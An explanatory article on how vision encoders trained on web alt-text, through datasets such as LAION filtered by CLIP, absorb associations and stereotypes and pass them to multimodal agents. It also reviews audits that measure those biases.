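# What implicit values vision encoders absorb from web captions and pass to multimodal agents

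## How an agent comes to see through a caption-trained encoder

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes in images as well as text and answers in text. It becomes a multimodal agent when software acts on those answers, for instance by clicking a button, buying a product or moving a robot arm. Language models work on vectors, lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, and cannot read pixels. Most VLMs therefore use a second network, the vision encoder, to turn images into vectors the language model can use. The best-known encoder families, OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP, learned from web images paired with the text that came with them.

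Many web captions are written to rank in searches or to sell goods. An encoder trained to match images to these captions also learns to associate certain people with certain words, and to give some image features heavy weight while ignoring others. These tendencies, which nobody specified, are called implicit values, though the term does not imply that an encoder holds beliefs. They matter for agents because the language model usually receives images only through the encoder.

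### From a shop page into training

The code of a shop page selling a red kettle might contain the address of a photo and alt-text such as "red enamel kettle 1.7 L free delivery", meant for people who cannot see the photo. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, copies the page. The makers of a training dataset then extract the photo and alt-text as a pair, and the alt-text becomes a web caption.

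LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million such pairs, was built from Common Crawl in this way. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's makers kept pairs whose text was relevant to the image, removed duplicates and low-quality entries, and resized every image to 256 × 256 pixels. LAION distributes only the addresses of its images, so the dataset shrinks as pages go offline. Girrbach and colleagues recovered about 91% of it in September 2022.

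CLIP learns from pairs like these by contrastive training. An image encoder turns each photo into one vector, and a text encoder turns each caption into another. Training pulls the two vectors of a pair together and pushes apart the vectors of photos and captions that do not belong together. For a batch of $N$ pairs the loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

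Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of photo $i$ and caption $j$, measured as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. $s_{ii}$ is the similarity of photo $i$ and its own caption. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for photo $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right photo for caption $i$.

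Suppose a batch holds the kettle, a red teapot and a dog on a beach, each with its caption, and the encoders currently give these similarities:

| | Kettle caption | Teapot caption | Dog caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle photo | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Teapot photo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Dog photo | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

With $\tau$ set to 0.1 for easy arithmetic, the kettle photo's row becomes $e^3$, $e^2$ and $e^0$, or about 20.1, 7.4 and 1. The right caption's share is 20.1 / 28.5, about 0.71, and the negative natural logarithm of that share is 0.35. The teapot photo contributes 0.17 and the dog photo 0.09. The columns give 0.17 for the kettle caption, 0.35 for the teapot caption and 0.09 for the dog caption. The loss is the average of all six numbers, about 0.20. Guessing evenly among three options would give $\log 3$, about 1.10.

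The next training step pushes the kettle photo away from each wrong caption in proportion to that caption's share of the row, which is 0.26 for the teapot and 0.035 for the dog. The loss therefore falls most when the encoder picks up features that separate what captions call a kettle from what they call a teapot. Encoding a scratch on the lid lowers the loss only if it helps to predict some word in a caption.

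SigLIP classifies every photo-caption combination in the batch separately as matching or not, rather than comparing captions against each other. The loss for each combination depends on its own similarity, not on a sum over the rest of the batch.

SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, processed 40 billion image-text samples during training, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University.

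### Associations, salience and omissions

Implicit values take three forms, and the kettle can illustrate each of them.

An association is a learned link between something visible and a word or an idea. If captions for photos of kitchens mention mothers more often than fathers, an encoder can come to place kitchen scenes nearer to the word "mother". Girrbach and colleagues labelled the perceived gender of people throughout LAION-400M and counted how often each gender appeared with various categories in the text. A straight-line fit on those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion (an image generator) models trained on that dataset. The fit suggests that captions contribute to the bias, but an experiment that changed the counts and retrained the encoder would be stronger evidence.

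Salience is how strongly a feature of an image affects the encoder's output compared with other features. A shop's captions may name the brand and colour of every kettle but the material of only a few. The logo could then affect the encoder's output more than whether the kettle is steel or plastic, although a buyer may care more about the material.

An encoder can represent visible details faintly or not at all when captions rarely mention them. Hardly anyone writes that a kettle stands upright or that its cord looks frayed. Researchers use the term reporting bias for this gap between what is in an image and what people bother to write about it. The gap need not involve any prejudice, but it would still make an agent worse at inspecting second-hand kettles.

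### From a new photo to an action

Muse Glimmer is a convenient example of how a finished agent processes a new photo, such as one of a kettle, because *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) gives the size of every part. Meta published this open agent model in October 2026 to run on consumer hardware. Its encoder comes from Meta's own Perception Encoder family rather than from CLIP or SigLIP, but the model processes the photo in the usual way.

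The encoder cuts the 448 × 448-pixel photo into a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that an encoder of this type first flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and converts the list into a vector. Layers of self-attention then combine information across patches, so the vector for a piece of handle also reflects the kettle around it. Muse Glimmer's encoder has 50 such layers and about 1.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), some 6% of the whole model.

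The connector, a small network, then converts the encoder's output into inputs for the language model. In Muse Glimmer, it merges each square of four neighbouring patches and converts the result into a vector as wide as the language model's. This produces 256 visual tokens, each covering 28 × 28 pixels. Larger images can take up to 4,096 tokens.

The language model reads these tokens together with the user's request. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, they simply enter the context like the vector of any word, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The whole path fits in one line, which *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) states in nearly this form:

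$$p(a \mid x, q) = f_\psi\big(a \mid [\,P_\theta(E_\phi(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

The encoder $E_\phi$ turns the image $x$ into patch vectors, and the connector $P_\theta$ turns those into visual tokens. The function $\mathrm{emb}$ turns the question $q$ into word vectors, and the square brackets mean that the two sequences are joined end to end. The language model $f_\psi$ uses the joined sequence to compute the probability of each answer $a$. The subscripts $\phi$, $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the encoder, connector and language model.

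The image appears in this formula only inside $E_\phi$. If two photos produce the same encoder output, the language model must treat them identically, however capable it is.

Contrastive training like CLIP's scores a single vector per image, but a VLM usually receives the patch vectors that the encoder would otherwise combine into that one. For example, IBM's document-search model in *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) uses a SigLIP 2 encoder without the final part that pools the patches into one vector. A stereotype measured on CLIP's single vector may therefore be stronger or weaker in the patch vectors that a language model receives.

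The agent's action is also text. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's family of open models, gives an example in which a user wants a train ticket to Rome. The model writes a call to a train-search function, with Athens as the departure point, for a surrounding program to run. An agent shopping for a kettle would write a similar call containing a product number.

### Frozen and trained parts

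Developers choose which parts to train at each stage. Contrastive training updates both the image encoder and the text encoder. To build a VLM, developers then usually keep the image encoder, discard the text encoder and add a language model already trained on text.

Developers often train the connector first because it starts out untrained. *GroundAnything* (2026), which presents a model for locating objects in images, describes a typical sequence. Its developers first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on images with captions. They then trained all three parts together, first on text and image-text data, then on visual questions, instructions and video. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder was first trained with a CLIP-style objective and likewise kept changing during joint training.

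Other developers never unfreeze the encoder. The *Fitting Vision Adapters* experiments train only the connector. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 kept its SigLIP encoder frozen while the language model learned to use it, whereas joint training altered the encoder of InternVL3, another open VLM. Meta froze Muse Glimmer's encoder throughout training, so alignment training could not change what the encoder extracts from a photo. Alignment training shapes a model's answers after pretraining, and Muse Glimmer's includes instruction examples, imitation of a larger model and reinforcement learning, partly from human feedback.

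Freezing the encoder saves computation, but whether it produces a better model is unsettled. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the published comparisons for VLMs as mixed. In its own tests, on a model that produces vectors for search, continuing to train the Gemma 4 encoder greatly improved results. These comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show how further training affects implicit values.

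### Encoders in current models

SigLIP weights remain a common starting point in 2026. *AMALIA-VL* (2026), a report on a VLM for European Portuguese, describes the simplest version of the design: a SigLIP 2 encoder, a two-layer connector and a language model. IBM's document-search model took its SigLIP 2 encoder from Granite Vision 5.0, an earlier IBM VLM, so one set of weights can pass through several products. Keye-VL-2.0, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, inherits an encoder based on SigLIP. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), its developers trained that encoder further to handle images at their original resolution, using SigLIP's own text encoder and the same caption-matching loss.

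Accuracy is a good reason for developers to choose a caption-trained encoder. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) paired many encoders with small language models and ranked the combinations by their average score on 11 benchmarks. The top nine combinations all used SigLIP 2 encoders.

Gemma 4 is harder to classify because Google's report says that its encoders are frozen but not how they were pretrained. The larger encoder has 27 layers and a width of 1,152, the same as the SigLIP 2 encoder in IBM's model, and Gemma 3 used SigLIP. But the Gemma 4 encoder has 550 million parameters, compared with 417 million in IBM's, and matching dimensions would not prove shared weights.

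Some developers no longer use a pretrained encoder. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the clearest case. Brown and colleagues note that its encoder started from random values and learned jointly with the language model. Moonshot's earlier VLM, described in the *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025), used an encoder called MoonViT. According to *MoonViT-V2*, AI4Industry's third-party model card for the K3 encoder, the older MoonViT started from SigLIP and the new one did not. The card also lists captions among K3's training data, so K3 still learns from captions even though its encoder didn't start from SigLIP's weights.

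The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no separate encoder. It feeds patches of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model through a single matrix of 35 million parameters. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) corrupted the image information at successive layers of this model and found that its output depended strongly on that information up to layer 22, near the midpoint. The early-to-middle layers therefore seem to act as an encoder. Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model without an encoder, but gave the successor, Inkling 2 Small, an encoder of 292 million parameters.

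Whether more developers will follow Kimi K3 depends partly on how much computation it takes. Brown and colleagues trained whole VLMs from scratch on shared data and counted the computation of every stage. Encoders trained jointly with the language model did as well on visual questions as encoders pretrained on the same images. Models without an encoder did worse, even when the language model was enlarged to make up for the missing parameters. Released encoders such as SigLIP 2 may still have an advantage, since they learned from far more data, and the study measured accuracy rather than bias. Its joint training also used captions written by Qwen2.5-VL, whose own encoder began with a CLIP-style objective. Such synthetic captions could in principle pass on tendencies from web captions, even when no encoder weights carry over.

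The designs of most closed models are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether agents built on them use a caption-trained encoder, a jointly trained one or none. For example, Google's Gemma 4 report ranks leading chat models and gives the architecture type and parameter count of each open one, but both entries are blank for the top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

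## Who writes web captions and how they are selected

Screen readers, which read web pages aloud for blind and partially sighted people, speak an image's alt-text in place of the image. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, tells page authors how to write alt-text, with separate advice for informative, decorative and complex images. In *Multimodal datasets*, an early audit of LAION-400M, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) contrast this guidance with actual alt-text, which is often missing, uninformative or cluttered with file names.

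Search engines use alt-text too, because it lets them index a picture without analysing its pixels. A shop owner who wants a kettle to appear in search results therefore has a reason to fill the picture's alt-text with the brand, the model and the words that buyers type. The writer of a family blog has less reason to add any alt-text.

Estimates of how many images have alt-text depend on which pages are counted. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, where 22% of images had no alt-text. About 11% of the images with alt-text had something useless, such as the word "blank". A study of 9.2 million tweets found alt-text in 0.1% of them. Datasets like LAION can't use an image without alt-text as a training pair, so sites with a motive or a tool for writing it supply a disproportionate share of the training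 pairs.

### The largest sources in LAION-5B

*Models All The Way Down*, a March 2024 investigation by Buschek and Thorp for the research project Knowing Machines, identifies the websites that supply the most pairs to LAION-5B, the 5.85-billion-pair successor to LAION-400M. Pinterest, where users collect images on boards, supplied nearly 155 million. Shopify, which hosts online shops, supplied 140 million, and SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, 72 million.

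Shopify, SlidePlayer and Pinterest fill in alt-text for different reasons. According to Buschek and Thorp, Shopify's merchants write it with their Google ranking in mind. SlidePlayer seems to generate it automatically from the text of the slides. Pinterest generates the captions on its pages from alt-text, so its users learned to write alt-text before posting an image.

The explanation for Pinterest may credit its users with too much of the alt-text. *MCM-DPO* (2025), which presents a method for generating alt-text, looked for examples written by Pinterest users and found alt-text in only 0.68% of the more than 22 million posts it collected. Either the site's software produced most of the alt-text that LAION took from Pinterest, or the two projects looked at very different parts of the site.

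Shopify accounts for 2.4% of LAION-5B, and the three sites together for about 6%. These counts do not show that most captions are advertising, and they leave out shops on other platforms. Hong and colleagues sorted the sources of about 400,000 image-text pairs from a similar dataset by topic, and e-commerce was among the most common categories, along with image hosting, technology, personal blogs and education. Buschek and Thorp write that alt-text most often describes what site owners want algorithms to see. That is plausible for shops, but they give no count of captions by purpose.

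### From 50 billion images to 5.85 billion

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they built the dataset:

1. They searched Common Crawl's records for image tags with alt-text.
2. A language detector labelled each text as English, another language or undetermined.
3. They downloaded the images and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, along with redundant, oversized or potentially malicious images.
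4. OpenAI's CLIP, or a multilingual version of it for text not labelled English, scored each pair. A pair stayed if the cosine similarity of image and text was at least 0.28 for English, or 0.26 for everything else.

The last step removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that the extraction keeps the image's address but not the address of the page where it appeared. A caption such as "our bestseller" is therefore separated from the page that would explain it. The site's owner may also replace the picture at that address before someone downloads it.

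The language labels are imprecise. The detector found no clear language in 1.27 billion of the surviving pairs. Schuhmann and colleagues looked through a sample of these and found that many showed products and places, with text that could include search keywords and product tags. Buschek and Thorp found 34 million captions labelled Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, but most of the ones they looked at were in English or another language.

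Filtering by similarity score matters more than any other selection step. Suppose three people post the same photo of a red kettle. The caption "red enamel kettle" might score 0.31 and be kept, while "DSC_0412" might score 0.15 and be dropped. "Grandma's wedding present" might score 0.22 and also be dropped, although it is true and a person wrote it. (These scores are invented.) The filter favours text that names what is visible, in words that CLIP has learned to associate with similar images. The highest scores go mostly to captions that repeat text printed in the image.

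A score of 0.28 has no inherent meaning. Buschek and Thorp report that LAION's developers chose the cut-offs by training a model on a sample of the data and comparing its performance on benchmarks such as ImageNet-1K, which tests how well a model sorts photos into 1,000 categories. Raising the cut-offs by 0.01 would have removed 937,489,831 pairs, or 16% of the dataset.

Many pairs score near the cut-off because it falls where pairs are still plentiful, and their number drops quickly at higher scores. About 90% of the raw pairs score below the cut-off, and only 22,645 pairs in the whole dataset score above 0.5. If the retained pairs were spread evenly between the cut-off and 0.5, a band 0.01 wide would hold a little over 4% of them.

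The score depends on both the image and the text, so Buschek and Thorp overstate the point when they conclude that image content plays no role in which pairs stay. But a difference of 0.01 in the score is weak evidence that one caption fits better than another, so small quirks of CLIP determined whether hundreds of millions of pairs were included.

### Filtering one encoder's data with another

Researchers then trained new CLIP models on LAION. The associations of the old encoder thus helped to determine which examples the new ones saw.

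OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the original CLIP. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe quote one of the dataset's makers, who said online that the text was usually a title joined to a description. Alt-text may therefore have played a smaller part in the original CLIP's training data than in the datasets later filtered with CLIP.

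Suppose the captions CLIP was trained on rarely called a woman in a lab coat a scientist. CLIP might then give a lower score to a new photo whose caption correctly does. More such pairs would fall below the 0.28 cutoff, and they would make up an even smaller share of the next encoder's training data than they do of the web. The *Appendix (LAION-5B)* warns in its datasheet that filtering may amplify biases already present in CLIP and on the web, and strongly advises against using the dataset in products.

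Hong and colleagues tested whether a CLIP filter removes some groups more than others. They used CommonPool, the unfiltered collection behind DataComp, a public benchmark for building image-text datasets. From a version with 12.8 million pairs they kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores, as DataComp's makers had done. They then computed a pass rate for each group, meaning the fraction of its pairs that survived. A group's share of the data changes as follows:

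$$\text{share after} = \text{share before} \times \frac{r_g}{r}$$

Here $r_g$ is the group's pass rate and $r$ is the overall rate, 0.30. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample and had a pass rate of 0.48, so filtering raises their share to about 57%. Most of the country domains with the lowest pass rates belonged to non-Western countries. Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" also passed less often than captions with other identity words.

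For gender, the researchers ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. The software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. This works out to pass rates of about 29% for male faces and 25% for female faces. Among children and teenagers, however, images labelled female passed more often.

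Rarity alone does not explain which people the filter removed. When the researchers used CLIP's own vectors to group the same faces by race, the groups, from lowest to highest pass rate, were Asian, White, Latino and Black. Captions that mention women passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate, even though images of women passed less often than images of men. This may be partly because captions containing an English keyword are mostly in English, which the filter favours.

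All the gender and race labels are software predictions, and such software makes more errors for some groups than for others. Hong and colleagues also caution that a lower pass rate for one group does not prove that CLIP reacts to the group itself, because pictures of that group may come from sites with worse alt-text.

The evidence on language is closer to an experiment. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) translated captions into English before filtering. Translation left the images unchanged but altered the mix of original languages that passed the filter, and models trained on the result performed better. The ordinary filter had been discarding useful images because of the language of their captions.

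CLIP filtering is meant to find accurate captions, but it can also increase the share of text written to sell. Most of the 20 large websites with the highest pass rates in CommonPool were stock-photo agencies and shops. Pinterest and WordPress are also common sources, but their pass rates were not among the highest. Sellers tend to name the object in the picture, which raises the CLIP score.

### Hateful captions

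Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Into the LAION's Den*, examined whether a larger dataset contains proportionally more hateful text. In 2023 they compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They drew 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger, and ran them through pysentimiento, a program trained to detect misogyny and racism. For each caption it gives a probability that the text is hateful, that it targets a particular group and that it is aggressive. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions for which at least one of these exceeds a threshold:

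$$\mathrm{HCR} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\max(p_i^{\text{hateful}},\,p_i^{\text{targeted}},\,p_i^{\text{aggressive}})>0.5\big]$$

$N$ is the number of captions, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. The study's main figure, a relative increase of 12%, is conservative because it compares the upper end of the confidence interval for the smaller dataset with the lower end for the larger one.

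The difference is statistically solid, but dataset size may not be the cause. LAION-400M had a stricter similarity cut-off of 0.3, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that the larger dataset's looser cut-off, or a worse part of Common Crawl, could explain the rise. They used a single classifier and did not know how well it works on different varieties of English.

The rate can also be much higher than the average of three per thousand among captions that contain particular words. In their 2021 audit, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe searched LAION-400M for captions containing "Latina" and found 37,769. In 28% of these pairs, the caption or the image's URL also contained a term from a short list of sexual words. The list included "hot" and "adult", so some of the matches were innocent. Still, an encoder learns its associations with "Latina" from the captions that contain the word, so the dataset-wide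 average has little bearing on them.

Removing explicit images doesn't remove all hateful captions. LAION scores each image on how likely it is to be unsafe for work. Among the LAION-2B-en image-caption pairs that scored below the recommended cut-off, the text classifier pysentimiento still rated 0.24% of captions as probably hateful.

### The data behind current encoders

Google trained SigLIP 2 on its WebLI dataset, which *PaLI* (2022) introduced. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that WebLI contains 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages. Google took 90% of the training pairs from English pages and 10% from pages in other languages, and filtered the data to reduce biases in how often groups appear and what they appear with. Google has not released WebLI, so outsiders cannot repeat the LAION audits on it.

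The large English share was a choice. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-caption pairs from the web without filtering by language, using both alt-text and page titles as captions. English made up 35% of the pairs, and seven less common languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, together made up 0.8%.

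Wang and colleagues trained encoders on three English datasets of 5 billion pairs each: one filtered by CLIP, one filtered by a classifier trained on web data, and one drawn from the raw data. The CLIP-filtered dataset gave the best results on standard Western-centred benchmarks, but both filtered datasets did worse than the raw one on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising household objects from many countries. A developer who tunes a filter on ImageNet would not notice this loss. *No Filter* (2024) found a similar trade-off when developers keep only English pairs.

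Some newer datasets avoid filtering by an older encoder. *Demystifying CLIP Data* introduced Meta's MetaCLIP, which matches raw captions against a list of concepts and balances the number of pairs per concept. The list derives from CLIP's, so MetaCLIP still inherits something from CLIP, but no encoder scores how well a caption fits its image. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to captions from around the world, again without a "teacher" model as a filter.

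Other developers keep the images but have machines write new captions. *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, starts from 2.9 billion pairs, most of them from LAION and two other alt-text collections. The final dataset has 103.8 million pairs, with new captions written by several VLMs. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) examines a machine-captioned corpus whose largest single source of images is DataComp. New captions can remove a seller's wording, but they cannot restore images that CLIP rejected years earlier because of their original alt-text.

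How well LAION can stand in for undisclosed data depends on the encoder. For open CLIP models trained on LAION, the audits describe the actual training data. DataComp-1B is similar to LAION because it also comes from Common Crawl and a CLIP filter. MONET excludes it because it overlaps so heavily with LAION and a similar collection called COYO. LAION is a weaker substitute for the training data of OpenAI's CLIP. Models trained on LAION-400M match or nearly match CLIP's accuracy, but OpenAI's captions came from different fields and a different selection process.

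SigLIP 2 was trained on WebLI, which contains the same type of text as LAION but was selected differently. LAION is good evidence that shop text, automatic captions and some abuse exist in web alt-text, but much poorer evidence of how common each is in WebLI. Even if SigLIP 2 and a LAION-trained encoder were similarly accurate, that would not show that their training captions had the same mix. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The choice of dataset predicted a model's measured bias better than its architecture or size did, and models trained on datasets with more sophisticated filtering tended to be more biased. A percentage measured on LAION therefore shouldn't be applied to an encoder trained on a different selection of the web, even if both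 selections were drawn from the same pages.

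## Stereotypes measured in the encoder

Researchers test an encoder for stereotypes by checking whether pictures of one group of people lie closer to certain words or other pictures than pictures of another group do. The embedding association test compares average similarities, while MaxSkew uses only the pictures that rank highest in a search.

### The embedding association test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to time how quickly people pair groups with ideas. The embedding association test uses cosine similarities instead of reaction times. It needs two sets of targets, $X$ and $Y$, usually pictures of two groups, and two sets of attributes, $A$ and $B$, such as career words and family words. Each target $w$ gets a score:

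$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size $d$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

In a hypothetical example with photos of two men and two women, the first man's photo has an average similarity of 0.22 to the career words and 0.19 to the family words, so its score is the difference, 0.03. The other man's photo scores 0.01, and the women's photos score 0.01 and −0.01. The average score is 0.02 for the men and 0 for the women, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.0163, so $d$ is about 1.2. This is a large effect by the usual convention (above 0.8), although the group averages differ by only 0.02.

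The sets can be all images, all text or a mixture. This choice matters because a VLM usually keeps only the image encoder. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) reports separate tests of CLIP's image and text encoders. The image vectors linked gender with career, while the typical biases in the text vectors concerned race and a link between gender and science. A test that compares photos with words may therefore detect a stereotype that comes from the text encoder and never reaches a VLM.

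In 2025, Ghate and colleagues compared 131 CLIP models by running 26 tests on each. Each test measured whether a group lay closer to pleasant or to unpleasant words and pictures. About 79% of the 3,406 results matched the direction of the associations psychologists find in people. The control tests, which compared flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, gave average effects above 1. Effects for race, gender and age were smaller and varied more between models.

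The direction of the social effects also depended on whether the test used images or text. Older people were closer to pleasant content than younger people were in image tests, but the reverse was true in text tests. Pictures of African Americans were on average closer to pleasant words than pictures of European Americans were, the opposite of the human pattern. People associate pleasant things more with women than with men, so a positive score on the gender test doesn't measure associations with jobs or competence.

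### MaxSkew

MaxSkew starts from a search. The researcher enters a prompt that mentions no group, such as "a photo of a doctor", and the encoder ranks a balanced set of pictures by similarity to it. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, define the measure for two genders. For any number of groups it is

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_{g\in G}\,\log\frac{\phi_g(k)}{1/|G|}$$

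where $\phi_g(k)$ is group $g$'s share of the top $k$ pictures and $|G|$ is the number of groups. If 80 of the top 100 doctors are men, the men's share is 1.6 times what balance would give, and the natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47. The women's term is negative, so MaxSkew is 0.47. An even split gives 0, and a page of nothing but men gives 0.69, as does a page of nothing but women. With seven racial groups the maximum rises to 1.95, so a gender score and a race score are not comparable.

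A small difference between two groups' average scores produces a large imbalance at the top of a ranking. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped similarity scores, and one group's average is half a standard deviation higher. That group would make up about 60% of the top half of the ranking but about 85% of the top 0.1%. A search that returns 100 faces out of 100,000 returns only the top 0.1%, so its results can look much more lopsided than a difference of half a standard deviation would suggest.

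### The So-B-IT audit

In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew up So-B-IT, a list of 374 words in ten categories, including crime, occupation and religion. The words could do harm if an encoder associated them with a particular group. They put each word into a prompt such as "a photo of a [word] person" and compared the prompt with photos from FairFace, a set of 108,501 face photos from Flickr that is balanced across seven racial groups and two genders. The photos show little more than a face, so nothing visible makes one person a better match for "felon" than another.

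Their effect size is a simpler version of $d$. They subtracted everyone else's average similarity to the prompt from the group's average, then divided by the standard deviation over all the photos. They also counted who appeared among the 100 closest faces for each word.

The encoders in this audit came out in 2021 and 2022, so its figures describe an older generation. The most detailed results are for a large model of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, trained on LAION-2B. The table gives the word most strongly associated with each of five groups in four of the categories.

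| Group | Crime and justice | Education and employment | Religion | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | psychopath, 0.32 | dumb, 0.33 | Jewish, 0.59 | attorney, 0.87 |
| Black | felon, 0.37 | underrepresented, 0.39 | primitive, 0.13 | porter, 0.48 |
| Latino/Hispanic | gang-related, 0.20 | undocumented, 0.64 | Jewish, 0.16 | counselor, 0.25 |
| Middle Eastern | terrorist, 1.05 | migrant, 0.28 | Jewish, 1.08 | historian, 0.44 |
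| East Asian | abnormal, 0.40 | smart, 0.44 | Buddhist, 0.80 | pianist, 0.50 |

The link between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist" is by far the strongest in the crime column. The other crime results are harder to interpret because nearly every word in that category is an accusation and the table shows only the top word for each group, so every group was bound to be paired with an accusation. The effect for "psychopath" and white faces is almost as large as the one for "felon" and Black faces. Effects of this size would be more convincing if they held across many related words.

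The religion column has a different weakness because the audit treats any departure from an even split as bias, even though most Buddhists live in Asia. A score of 0.80 for "Buddhist" may partly reflect the actual demographics of Buddhists, an explanation that does not apply to "terrorist" or "felon".

FairFace labels race but not nationality, so the audit can only show which faces the encoder places near words about migration. "Undocumented" (0.64) and "immigrant" (0.28) were closest to Latino faces, and "migrant" (0.28) was closest to Middle Eastern faces.

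For gender, "ambitious" was the behaviour word most closely associated with men (0.53) and "bossy" the one most closely associated with women (0.60). "Terrorist" was also associated more with men (0.75). The largest occupational effects were for "princess" with women (1.09) and "delivery man" with men (0.95), but these are poor evidence of a stereotype because the words already specify a gender.

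Some searches also returned mostly one combination of race and gender, a pattern that a test of either alone would miss. More than half of the faces returned for "homemaker" were Indian women, who would make up about 7% of a balanced result. The search for "CEO" returned mainly white men. By category, gender imbalance was greatest for occupations, and racial imbalance was greatest for religion, politics and education.

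The four encoders can't be ranked by overall bias because their order was different for gender and race. OpenCLIP's results were the most imbalanced on gender and the least imbalanced on race. DebiasCLIP, a version of CLIP altered to reduce gender bias, had the least gender imbalance but the most racial imbalance.

### Harmful labels by skin tone

*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas et al., 2025) describes an experiment closer to what a product might do. Hazirbas et al. had encoders label people in the Casual Conversations datasets, which hold more than 70,000 videos. They tested CLIP in three sizes, as well as BLIP-2, a 2023 model also trained to write captions.

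The possible labels were the 1,000 ImageNet categories plus "people" and "face". For each image, the researchers took the five labels the encoder placed closest to it and counted the result as harmful if most of them would be harmful when applied to a person. For the largest CLIP model, the most common harmful labels were primates, followed by "pig" and "cockroach".

The harmful rate was 72.9% for people with the darkest skin tone on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale and 21.6% for people with lighter skin, compared with 44.5% and 6.7% for BLIP-2. Hazirbas emphasises that BLIP-2 has the larger ratio, almost 7 to 1, even though it does better on standard vision tasks. But BLIP-2's harmful rate was lower for both groups, and the gap between them was 38 percentage points instead of 51. Which model is worse depends on whether one compares ratios or differences.

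CLIP ViT-B/32 gave harmful labels to a larger share of cisgender women than cisgender men (57.5% versus 27.5%), while BLIP-2 gave them to a larger share of the men (45.7% versus 33.6%).

The high overall rates are partly due to the test's design. Most ImageNet categories are objects or animals, and the researchers added only two general labels for people, so at least three of the top five labels had to come from the ImageNet list, even for an ordinary portrait. This cannot explain why the rates differ so much by skin tone, although differences in lighting might contribute.

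For 245 of the 5,566 people, the labels were harmful in every video. Masks, glasses and beards considerably reduced the rate of harmful labels, which suggests that many of these labels depended on the face rather than the room behind it.

### First impressions of faces

People judge strangers' character from their faces quickly and not very accurately. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested whether 43 CLIP models rank faces the way people do.

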